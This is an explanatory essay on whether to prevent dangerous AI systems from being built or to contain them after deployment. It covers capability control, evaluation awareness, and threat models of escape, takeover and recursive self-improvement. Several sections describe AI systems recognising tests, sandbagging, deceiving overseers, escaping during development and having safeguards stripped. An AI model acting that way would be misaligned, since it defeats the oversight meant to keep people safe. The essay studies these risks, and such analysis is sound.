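# Preventing Dangerous AI Systems from Being Built or Containing Them After Deployment: The Strategic Debate

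## What is the difference between preventing a dangerous AI system and containing it?

Preventing a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system means stopping anyone from training or developing it. Containment limits what an existing system can do or who can use it, through safeguards, monitoring, restricted access or shutdown. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which of these two broad defences to rely on more.

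The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and what may follow them. These models are neural networks, and training one produces a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Training and running a model both take computing work, called compute, which researchers measure in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

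A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A superintelligent system far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters of prevention worry most about a system that is both, but a model that follows every instruction can also be dangerous if the person instructing it wants to build a weapon.

### The life of a model

Suppose a company sets out to build a model more capable than any existing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, describes roughly the stages the company would go through, though in practice the stages overlap and many models do not complete them all.

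In the research stage, the company's staff collect and clean data, test designs in small experiments and arrange a supply of chips. Prevention here would mean forbidding a line of research or refusing permission for a large training run. There is no dangerous system to contain yet, so a company that relies on containment spends the time forecasting what the model will be able to do and building safeguards to match. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, urged developers to go further and avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle, which is prevention at the level of a single company.

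The next stage is the training run. Developers first pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The best-known proposals for prevention target this stage, either by limiting the compute a developer may use or by ordering the run to stop. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, so a limit on pre-training alone would miss part of what makes a model more capable. Containment during the run means guarding the computers against thieves and testing unfinished versions for dangerous behaviour.

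The end of a training run matters more to this debate than any product launch, because the weights then exist. METR pointed out that a company can end the risk from outside users by taking a model offline, and the risk from its own staff's use by stopping that use. Stored weights remain a danger as long as someone might steal them. Unless the company deletes every copy, it now has a model to contain, and prevention can apply only to later models.

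Next, the company uses the model for its own work, which is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how different this can be from what customers get. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let the model change experimental code or launch training runs. Containment at this stage means limiting what the model may access, recording what it does, and having people or other programs monitor it. Prevention is also possible here, because a rule could stop the company from using the model to do the research that produces a more capable successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

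In a limited release, chosen customers send requests to the model while it runs on computers the company controls. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and responses, close accounts, or shut down the service. A regulator could also block the release. This would be containment, even if newspapers called it a ban, because the model would still exist and the company's staff could still use it.

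After general release, millions of people use the model under the same controls, and some look for ways around them. Users can still sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Other developers can train their own models to imitate the model's answers, a method called distillation, which spreads its abilities even while the weights stay secret. The company can withdraw its model at any time, but this doesn't remove the models that others have trained to imitate it.

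If the company later publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, it can no longer contain the model. It cannot recall the model, and other people can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. Any remaining protection comes from the company's earliest choices, such as leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or from how well the rest of society has prepared.

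### What counts as deployment

The phrase "after deployment", which people often use to describe when containment happens, is ambiguous. In one sense the company deployed the hypothetical model as soon as its staff began to use it, perhaps months before any customer saw it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only by the organisation that developed it. They examined over 20 legal texts from the United States and the European Union, some in force and some proposed, and found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

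How a law settles the question decides which systems it reaches. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026:

- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use explicitly, though neither defines key terms such as using a model "extensively".
- The European Union's AI Act appears to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exception for systems that serve scientific research alone.
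- A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system to outsiders.

Under the federal proposal, the company could let its model write the code for a successor for a year without facing enforcement. Tests "before deployment" have the same weakness if they come just before public release. METR objected that by then an employee may already have misused the model, or the model may already have interfered with the company's research.

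### From prohibition to resilience

Several strategies fall between forbidding a system and simply preparing for its effects. The table orders the strategies from strictest to loosest.

| Strategy | The rule | What happens to the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent prohibition | Nobody may build AI beyond a certain level, and the rule has no end date | The company never starts the training run |
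| Pause | Developers temporarily stop work on more capable models | The run waits |
| Pacing | Capabilities keep advancing, but more slowly | The run happens later, or on a smaller scale |
| Approval model by model | A regulator decides on each model separately | The run or the release goes ahead if the company proves its case |
| Containment | Developers may build, and must then limit what the model does and who uses it | The company trains the model, watches it and restricts access |
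| Resilience | Society gets ready to withstand harm and recover from it | The model may reach anyone; hospitals, banks and software maintainers prepare |

The rows overlap. Approval counts as prevention if the regulator decides before the training run, and as containment if it decides after training but before release. Either way, the company would probably have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that a given system will not cause unacceptable harm in a given use. A prohibition that ends once certain conditions are met falls between a permanent ban and a pause.

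The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups resilience measures by how they deal with a shock. Some resist it beforehand, such as screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Others absorb it (quarantines, or cutting infected computers off from a network), help people recover (vaccine stockpiles, offline backups), or adapt society so that the next shock does less damage. Most of these examples come from dangers older than AI, and the report found little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI.

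Hardly anyone supports one approach and rejects the others. Supporters of a pause have asked for audits and legal liability in the same document. Stix and colleagues, who focus on containing models inside companies, recommend "Swiss cheese" layers of protection, each covering holes in the next, and include emergency plans drawn up with governments. METR wants testing before release to continue alongside restraints that apply earlier. The two sides disagree about which layer must work when the others fail. People who rely on prevention may welcome better monitoring but still think it reckless to build a system whose safety depends on it, while an advocate of containment may accept an emergency halt and still expect companies to build the system under normal circumstances.

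### How the debate developed

The disagreement predates current AI systems. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired (2000) that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a new kind of danger because their products might copy themselves. He rejected defensive "shields" against each because he thought the technologies were too powerful to shield against in the time available, and that the side effects of building the shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", he wrote, by which he meant limiting the development of such technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with large commercial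 markets, and expected resistance to the loss of privacy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave containment a more exact vocabulary in the book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom separated capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which gives it goals that suit human interests. *Superintelligence 13*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, lists the main forms of capability control:

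- boxing, which keeps the AI's contact with the outside world to a minimum;
- incentives, which arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays;
- stunting, which holds down its abilities or its information;
- tripwires, which are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown if the AI crosses a line.

John Danaher, summarising Bostrom's book for IEET, an ethics institute, explained that either kind of control would have to be in place before an AI became superintelligent, because it might be impossible to constrain afterwards. According to the reading-group summary, boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and a less careful developer's unconstrained AI could overtake the controlled one. The summary therefore likens capability control to slowing down AI research, since both give people time to find a better solution. This comparison blurs the line between the two defences.

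On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought the demand for prevention to a mass audience with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) the institute said it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market, and it suggested measuring a system's power by the compute used to train it. No major developer paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing the risk of extinction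 from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The one-sentence statement recommended no particular strategy, so people on either side of this debate could sign it.

In October 2025 the institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. This time the institute did not set a fixed number of months. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right, and the Center for AI Safety judged them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's web pages give different signature totals, with 71,390 on the statement's own page and 134,015 on its list of open letters.

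In 2026 lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and it became clearer who spoke for each camp. The Future of Life Institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argue for prohibition. Yudkowsky had complained in 2023 that a six-month pause was far too short and asked for an indefinite halt. At a panel in November 2026, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak said a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026). The most prominent voices for pacing are company leaders. Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 with the public support of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind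 and Elon Musk.

Much of the practical work on containment also comes from companies and from outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, where Stix and most of her colleagues work. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known advocates of resilience.

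## Why do some think containment cannot be relied on?

Supporters of prevention have five main reasons for distrusting containment. Each rests on its own premises, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Some failures allow no second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail on a small scale and fixing what went wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that this method stops working for superintelligence. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into two periods. In the first, "Before", AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so developers can test them and survive their mistakes. In the second, "After", a system could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers must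 give that system acceptable goals using only what they learned Before, and if they get it wrong, nobody will be left to try again.

Much depends on how much changes between the period when an AI system would lose a conflict with people and the period when it could win one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a country's dictator by first making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still deny him the job. An AI system that would lose a conflict has a similar reason to cooperate, whatever its goals. Developers could try to trick a weak system into believing it has a chance to seize power, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system naive enough to be fooled is not the one developers need to know about.

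Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses space probes to show how hard it is to succeed without a second attempt. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could repair faults after it reached Mars, but one of these updates ended the mission. Sent in November 1982 to protect the lander's ageing battery, it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Ten years later NASA launched Mars Observer, and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce those conditions. NASA knew the relevant physics, whereas AI developers, in Yudkowsky's view, understand very little of what happens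 inside their models.

The main objection to this view is that serious failures would show up early. In the online discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one researcher in alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, expects a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and given more responsibility. AI systems would govern a real town and then a real province before one ran a country. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If humanity fails, the researcher thinks, it will have "had many shots and missed them all". Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly argued in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve.

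Other participants in that discussion replied that gradual progress does not close the gap. Developers may catch many plots and improve their monitoring after each one, but the real test of that monitoring comes only when a system can take over, and nobody can repeat that test. A system that planned well would also avoid giving itself away early. One participant allowed that a system with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected more powerful systems to replace it soon, and people would then get a warning.

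Much of this dispute is about how much the lessons from weak systems will carry over to strong ones. Nobody in it denies that developers can learn from earlier failures. Commenters on *Irretrievability* quoted the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Sam Marks and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had all stressed such learning, and then argued over whether Yudkowsky had ever disagreed. One commenter observed that the question is quantitative and that the essay does not settle it. Mars Observer failed in new conditions, but a participant in the other discussion pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Historical comparisons can show that an untested final step is dangerous, but not how likely AI developers are to get it wrong.

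### Overseers may miss what a more capable system finds

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people could not control a superintelligence even with good preparation. His *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful human control as five abilities: to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A system whose goals differ from its overseers' has a reason to resist all five. A superintelligence would also be faster than its overseers and better at strategy, and it would need to find only one gap that they missed.

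Aguirre adds that control would be weak even without a conflict. He imagines a chief executive who experiences only a week for about every year that passes at the company. Even if the staff were entirely loyal, the executive would approve decisions too late or without understanding them. Competition would worsen the problem by encouraging companies to hand over more decisions. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and is one of the people building frontier models, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 435*, that the essay touches on some of the hardest parts of AI safety (Clark, 2025).

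An obvious objection is that a system more intelligent than its overseers still cannot escape if they leave it no way out, just as a prisoner can be cleverer than the guards and remain in the cell. Overseers choose the system's hardware, information and permissions, and they can use other AI systems to help them watch it.

The usual reply is that a sealed system is useless. Anyone who builds a superintelligence will want its advice, computer code or scientific discoveries, and each of these gives it a way to affect the world. Builders therefore have to trade some security for usefulness, and how much depends on what they want the system to do. A system that only proves theorems needs far fewer permissions than one that runs a company. Aguirre himself accepts that developers may be able to build a controlled superintelligence through systems that come with mathematical proofs about their behaviour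 and gain abilities gradually, but he thinks they would have to reverse most of their current priorities to do so.

### What mathematics rules out

Some computer scientists have gone further and argued that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can solve this problem correctly for every program and input.

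Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist. Their proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker, Harm(R, D). It takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm humans.
2. Choose any other program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone while it is running.
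3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and afterwards does something that harms humans.
4. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to do harm. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets that far. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T finishes.
5. Give HaltHarm to the checker. Its answer also reveals whether T finishes.
6. Since this works for every T and I, the checker solves the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

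To apply this to AI, the paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run and would take the state of the world as its input. Containing it would then require predicting whether each possible program would cause harm.

The proof shows that no single procedure can give the right answer about every program. A particular system may still be checkable, especially if its builders designed it to be checked. The paper's standard for containment is also demanding, because the overseer must block harmful actions and allow all others. Given a precise definition of harm, the theorem does not rule out a more cautious checker that blocks everything it fails to prove safe, including some harmless programs. Time limits also help. If a program must stop after a million steps, anyone can find out whether it finishes within the limit by running it in isolation for that many steps.

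One of the paper's own examples illustrates the difference. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 the authors noted that no one had yet been able to analyze about 40 programs with only five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains unsolvable, but people resolved those particular programs one by one.

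Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that people rightly feel confident running billions of ordinary programs with no formal guarantee of safety. But they doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to superintelligence, because a system meant to help with epidemics or climate change would have to deal with the whole world and could not stay within the restrictions that make proofs possible. This may be true, but it is an engineering judgement that does not follow from the theorem. They also note a result that complicates prevention, which is that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent. A regulator enforcing a ban would therefore need something easier to measure, such as compute.

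### A capable agent may recognise a test

Most plans for containment involve testing a model and then deciding how much freedom to give it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that this cannot work for "long-term planning agents", AI systems that choose their actions for results far in the future. Such an agent may achieve its goal more fully if it deceives people or prevents them from interfering. If it is capable enough, it also has a reason to behave well during a test, because failing would take away its chance to pursue its goal later.

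An agent's good behaviour in a test proves little if it had no real opportunity to seize control, but giving it one could cause the disaster the test was supposed to predict. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. If tests cannot reveal which agents are dangerous, they also cannot determine which ones to ban, which helps explain the focus on resources.

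A program can behave differently in a test without being intelligent. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (AI Impacts, 2023), Korzekwa describes an experiment with simulated organisms that copied themselves and evolved. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, the researcher Charles Ofria measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that outpaced its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop copying themselves when they received them.

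Language models can also identify tests, and some mention it in their written reasoning. When Apollo Research showed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 the transcript of an alignment test and asked what the conversation was for, the model almost always answered correctly. Later models seem to identify tests more often as training goes on. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an online review of the evidence, describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, with "honeypots", artificial situations designed to elicit misbehavior. On one set of these, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 20% of cases early in post-training and 80% by the end. Anthropic noted that the set closely resembled situations used in training, so the model may partly have learned to recognize this type of test. The review also reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini mentioned tests more often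 after training meant to stop them from scheming, and after ordinary training to improve their abilities.

A model's ability to notice that it is being tested is dangerous only if it changes what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes two ways this could happen. In a test of ability, a model might do badly on purpose to avoid being restricted. In a test of character, it might act more honestly than it would in ordinary use.

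The evidence that recognising tests changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed an Anthropic model's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognising tests had made it behave better. Hobbhahn cautions that questions about cause and effect remain. Suppressing the features might also have affected the model in other ways.

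*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted or removed remarks about testing in the middle of open-weight models' reasoning and found only a limited effect on the models' behaviour. This is evidence against treating every such remark as a sign of deception. Recognising a test could still affect behaviour, though, because a model might register the test even after researchers delete the remark about it.

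Defenders of testing can point out that testers could make deception harder by using more realistic situations, studying the model's internal activity and watching what it does in ordinary use. Yudkowsky and Soares object that interpreting a model's internal activity requires a theory of how it thinks, and that nobody can fully check this theory until the model has a real opportunity to seize power. Watching the model in ordinary use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it can only begin after the model has been deployed.

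Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* notes that a model can also gain dangerous abilities after it is tested, for example when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. In one case, researchers removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. Future agents may also keep learning while people use them, which would make earlier test results out of date.

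### Harm can come before release

Rules for ordinary products focus on what happens after a product reaches the public. A faulty brake line on a prototype car endangers no one outside the factory until somebody drives the car on a public road. Korzekwa found the same assumption in many proposals for governing AI, in which a company builds the system, someone evaluates it, and the company then either releases it or keeps working on it. He cites a US Department of Defense diagram that shows no formal evaluation until the system has been developed or bought.

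Korzekwa argues that a capable AI system could cause harm while it is still in development. It might find a weakness in its developers' computers or persuade an employee to give it more access. He points out that such an escape may not require much intelligence. In 1988 the Morris worm, which could not make high-level decisions, infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet within a day. Product-safety rules require approval before a product is given any influence, but an AI system that escaped could seek more influence than anyone meant to give it.

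People can also cause harm before a model is released, and METR warns of theft and misuse by staff. Researchers sometimes deliberately build dangerous versions of a model to study how to make other models safer, and the Centre for Future Generations worries that someone could steal or accidentally release one. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that once a company has spent a great deal of money and effort on a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it.

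But rules can start earlier without banning development. Governments already regulate how laboratories handle dangerous viruses, though these are not products for sale. A law could require security during training, limit internal use and make developers report accidents. Korzekwa asks for policies that recognise that public risk begins during development. He does not call for a ban, and he thinks product-style rules may be useful as part of a broader approach.

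This argument therefore supports early containment about as well as it supports prevention. It favours prevention only with the added premise that developers could not secure or safely test the system. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that premise and urges governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to demand safety guarantees before work begins.

### Containment has to succeed every time

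Even good safeguards may fail eventually if companies rely on them often enough. Suppose that each new system has a probability *p* of escaping containment and causing a disaster. The probability that one system causes no disaster is 1 − *p*. If the systems are independent of one another, the probability that none of *n* systems does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the probability of at least one disaster is

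1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each system has a 1% risk of causing a disaster and 50 systems are built, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Twelve companies that each built four frontier models would produce 48 systems. The table gives the probability for other values.

| Risk per system | 10 systems | 50 systems | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
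| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

To keep the total risk from 50 systems below 1%, developers would have to keep the risk from each one to about 1 in 5,000.

The sum is correct, but its assumptions may not hold. One is that the systems fail independently. Developers use similar training methods and safeguards, so a flaw in one system may exist in all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that every system has the same fatal flaw and a 99% chance that none does. The probability of at least one disaster is then only 1%, however many systems there are, but if disaster happens, all 50 systems fail. If the systems were independent, the chance of even ten failures among them would be less than one in a billion. Shared flaws make disasters rarer but much larger, and are especially bad for any plan in which some AI systems guard against others.

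The calculation also assumes a constant *p*, although the risk may rise or fall as developers gain experience and models gain abilities. If the risk starts at 1% and halves after every ten systems, the total over 50 systems is about 18%. If it doubles after every ten instead, the total is about 96%. Optimists expect developers to learn faster than the danger grows, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the lessons to stop applying at the worst moment. The formula cannot be used to settle this disagreement, because its result depends on the values chosen for *p*, and nobody has a reliable estimate of *p* for systems that don't yet exist.

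Adding a second safeguard can also lower the total risk. If the first fails 1% of the time and the second catches nine out of ten of those failures, the risk per system falls to 0.1%, and the risk of at least one failure across 50 systems falls to about 5%. This holds only if the safeguards fail for different reasons, and an AI system that deceives its human overseers might deceive an automated monitor in the same way.

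The same arithmetic applies to prevention. A ban on superintelligence also has to hold every year and against every developer, and a 1% annual chance of failure adds up to about 39% over 50 years. Supporters of a ban can reply that if it fails, there may still be time to stop or contain the system, whereas if containment fails, only society's resilience is left. The comparison then depends on how bad a single failure would be. Yudkowsky calls a bet that leaves the gambler with nothing to bet again "gambler's ruin". If society can survive failures, it can recover and improve its safeguards, so the total damage matters most, but if one failure is fatal, only the chance of avoiding any failure matters.

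### Which arguments apply to present models

The arguments differ in how capable a system has to be before they apply.

| Reason for distrust | Present models | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | Rarely: developers can usually withdraw or retrain a model, though they cannot recall public weights | Applies if the system could overpower people |
| Overseers miss gaps | In part, where a model works faster than people can check or knows a subject better | Applies across nearly all mental tasks |
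| The system recognises tests | Models do notice tests; the effect on their behaviour is uncertain | Applies more strongly, and testers might see no sign of it |
| Harm before release | Applies to theft and misuse by staff, and to accidents during internal use | Applies, with a greater risk of escape during development |
| Repeated risk | Applies, mostly to harm that society would survive | Applies, and a single failure might be final |

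The theorem about harmful programs fits neither column well, since it is as true of a word processor as of a superintelligence.

For present models, most of these problems are reasons to improve containment through tighter security, earlier rules and less trust in any one test. The case for prohibition rests mainly on systems that could overpower their overseers, so it also depends on whether anyone could recognise such a system in time to stop it.

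## When would it become too late to stop?

It may become too late to stop a dangerous AI system long before the system hurts anybody. A point of no return is a moment after which people can no longer prevent or reverse a bad outcome, even if the harm comes later. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied this idea to AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, arguing that the date to worry about is the day when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly.

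Kokotajlo gave three examples of how it could become too late to stop while life still looked normal. A company might have a superhuman AI agent safely contained, but nobody would know how to align it and rivals would be about to build and release their own. Weak AI systems might earn so much money that no government could slow them down. Or persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that nobody could get governments to take the risk seriously, even though AI was still poor at most other things. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who compared such cases to climate change, where the effects come long after people could have prevented them.

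The practical deadline is earlier still, because prevention takes time. If governments need three years to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections, they have to start at least three years before the point of no return. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on automated AI research, notes that earlier systems for checking arms treaties took decades to build.

People in this debate have proposed at least five such points, and each would remove a different option.

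| Proposed point | What people could no longer do |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes or steals the weights of a dangerous model | Withdraw the model |
| AI research runs faster than people can review it | Check each model before it helps to build the next |
| A system spreads and resists shutdown | Switch it off |
| Chips and methods become widespread | Enforce a ban on development |
| Economies and governments depend on AI | Give it up at a price they would accept |

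### Copies of a dangerous model

The simplest case involves stored weights, which METR has warned about. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a thief could take a model without its owner noticing. Publication is easy to see, but people may not discover a model's harmful ability until months later.

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall the copies, but governments and companies may still be able to limit the harm. Serving a large model to many users takes many chips, which authorities could try to control. If the model is good at breaking into computers, software companies can repair the weaknesses it exploits, so the same weights become less dangerous over time. A model that helps people design a pathogen is harder to defend against, because vaccines take longer to make and distribute than software updates. Whether a release is a point of no return depends on what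 the model can do and how quickly others can prepare.

### AI research that outruns its reviewers

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

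Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI systems helping to build better AI systems. Building a better model means thinking of a change, writing the code, running an experiment, judging the result and adding what works to the next large training run. If AI systems do part of this work, each new model can speed up work on its successor. Whether progress then accelerates depends on whether research speeds up faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of a model's efficiency takes 12 months, and each further doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, the next ones take 9 months, then under 7, then about 5. If instead the research needed doubles each time and its speed rises by only half, the next doublings take 16 and about 21 months.

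By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's newly merged code, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest a better step. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

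OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives a similar account. The company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in the company's November update, agents succeeded without help on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running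 of trained models.

METR measures the underlying abilities with what it calls a time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR gives people and models the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, the usual curve gives the model a probability of success of

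1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Another year at that rate would bring them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

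The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

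A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with companies' records of how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

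Even so, research at one company may already be going much faster. METR studied progress from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that the rate of progress has doubled since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

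Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster the research itself would have to be for overall progress to double:

1. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Should they have supplied half of the original growth, they must now improve three times as fast; at two-thirds, two and a half times. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
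2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times the discoveries then require four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further, perhaps to ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year.

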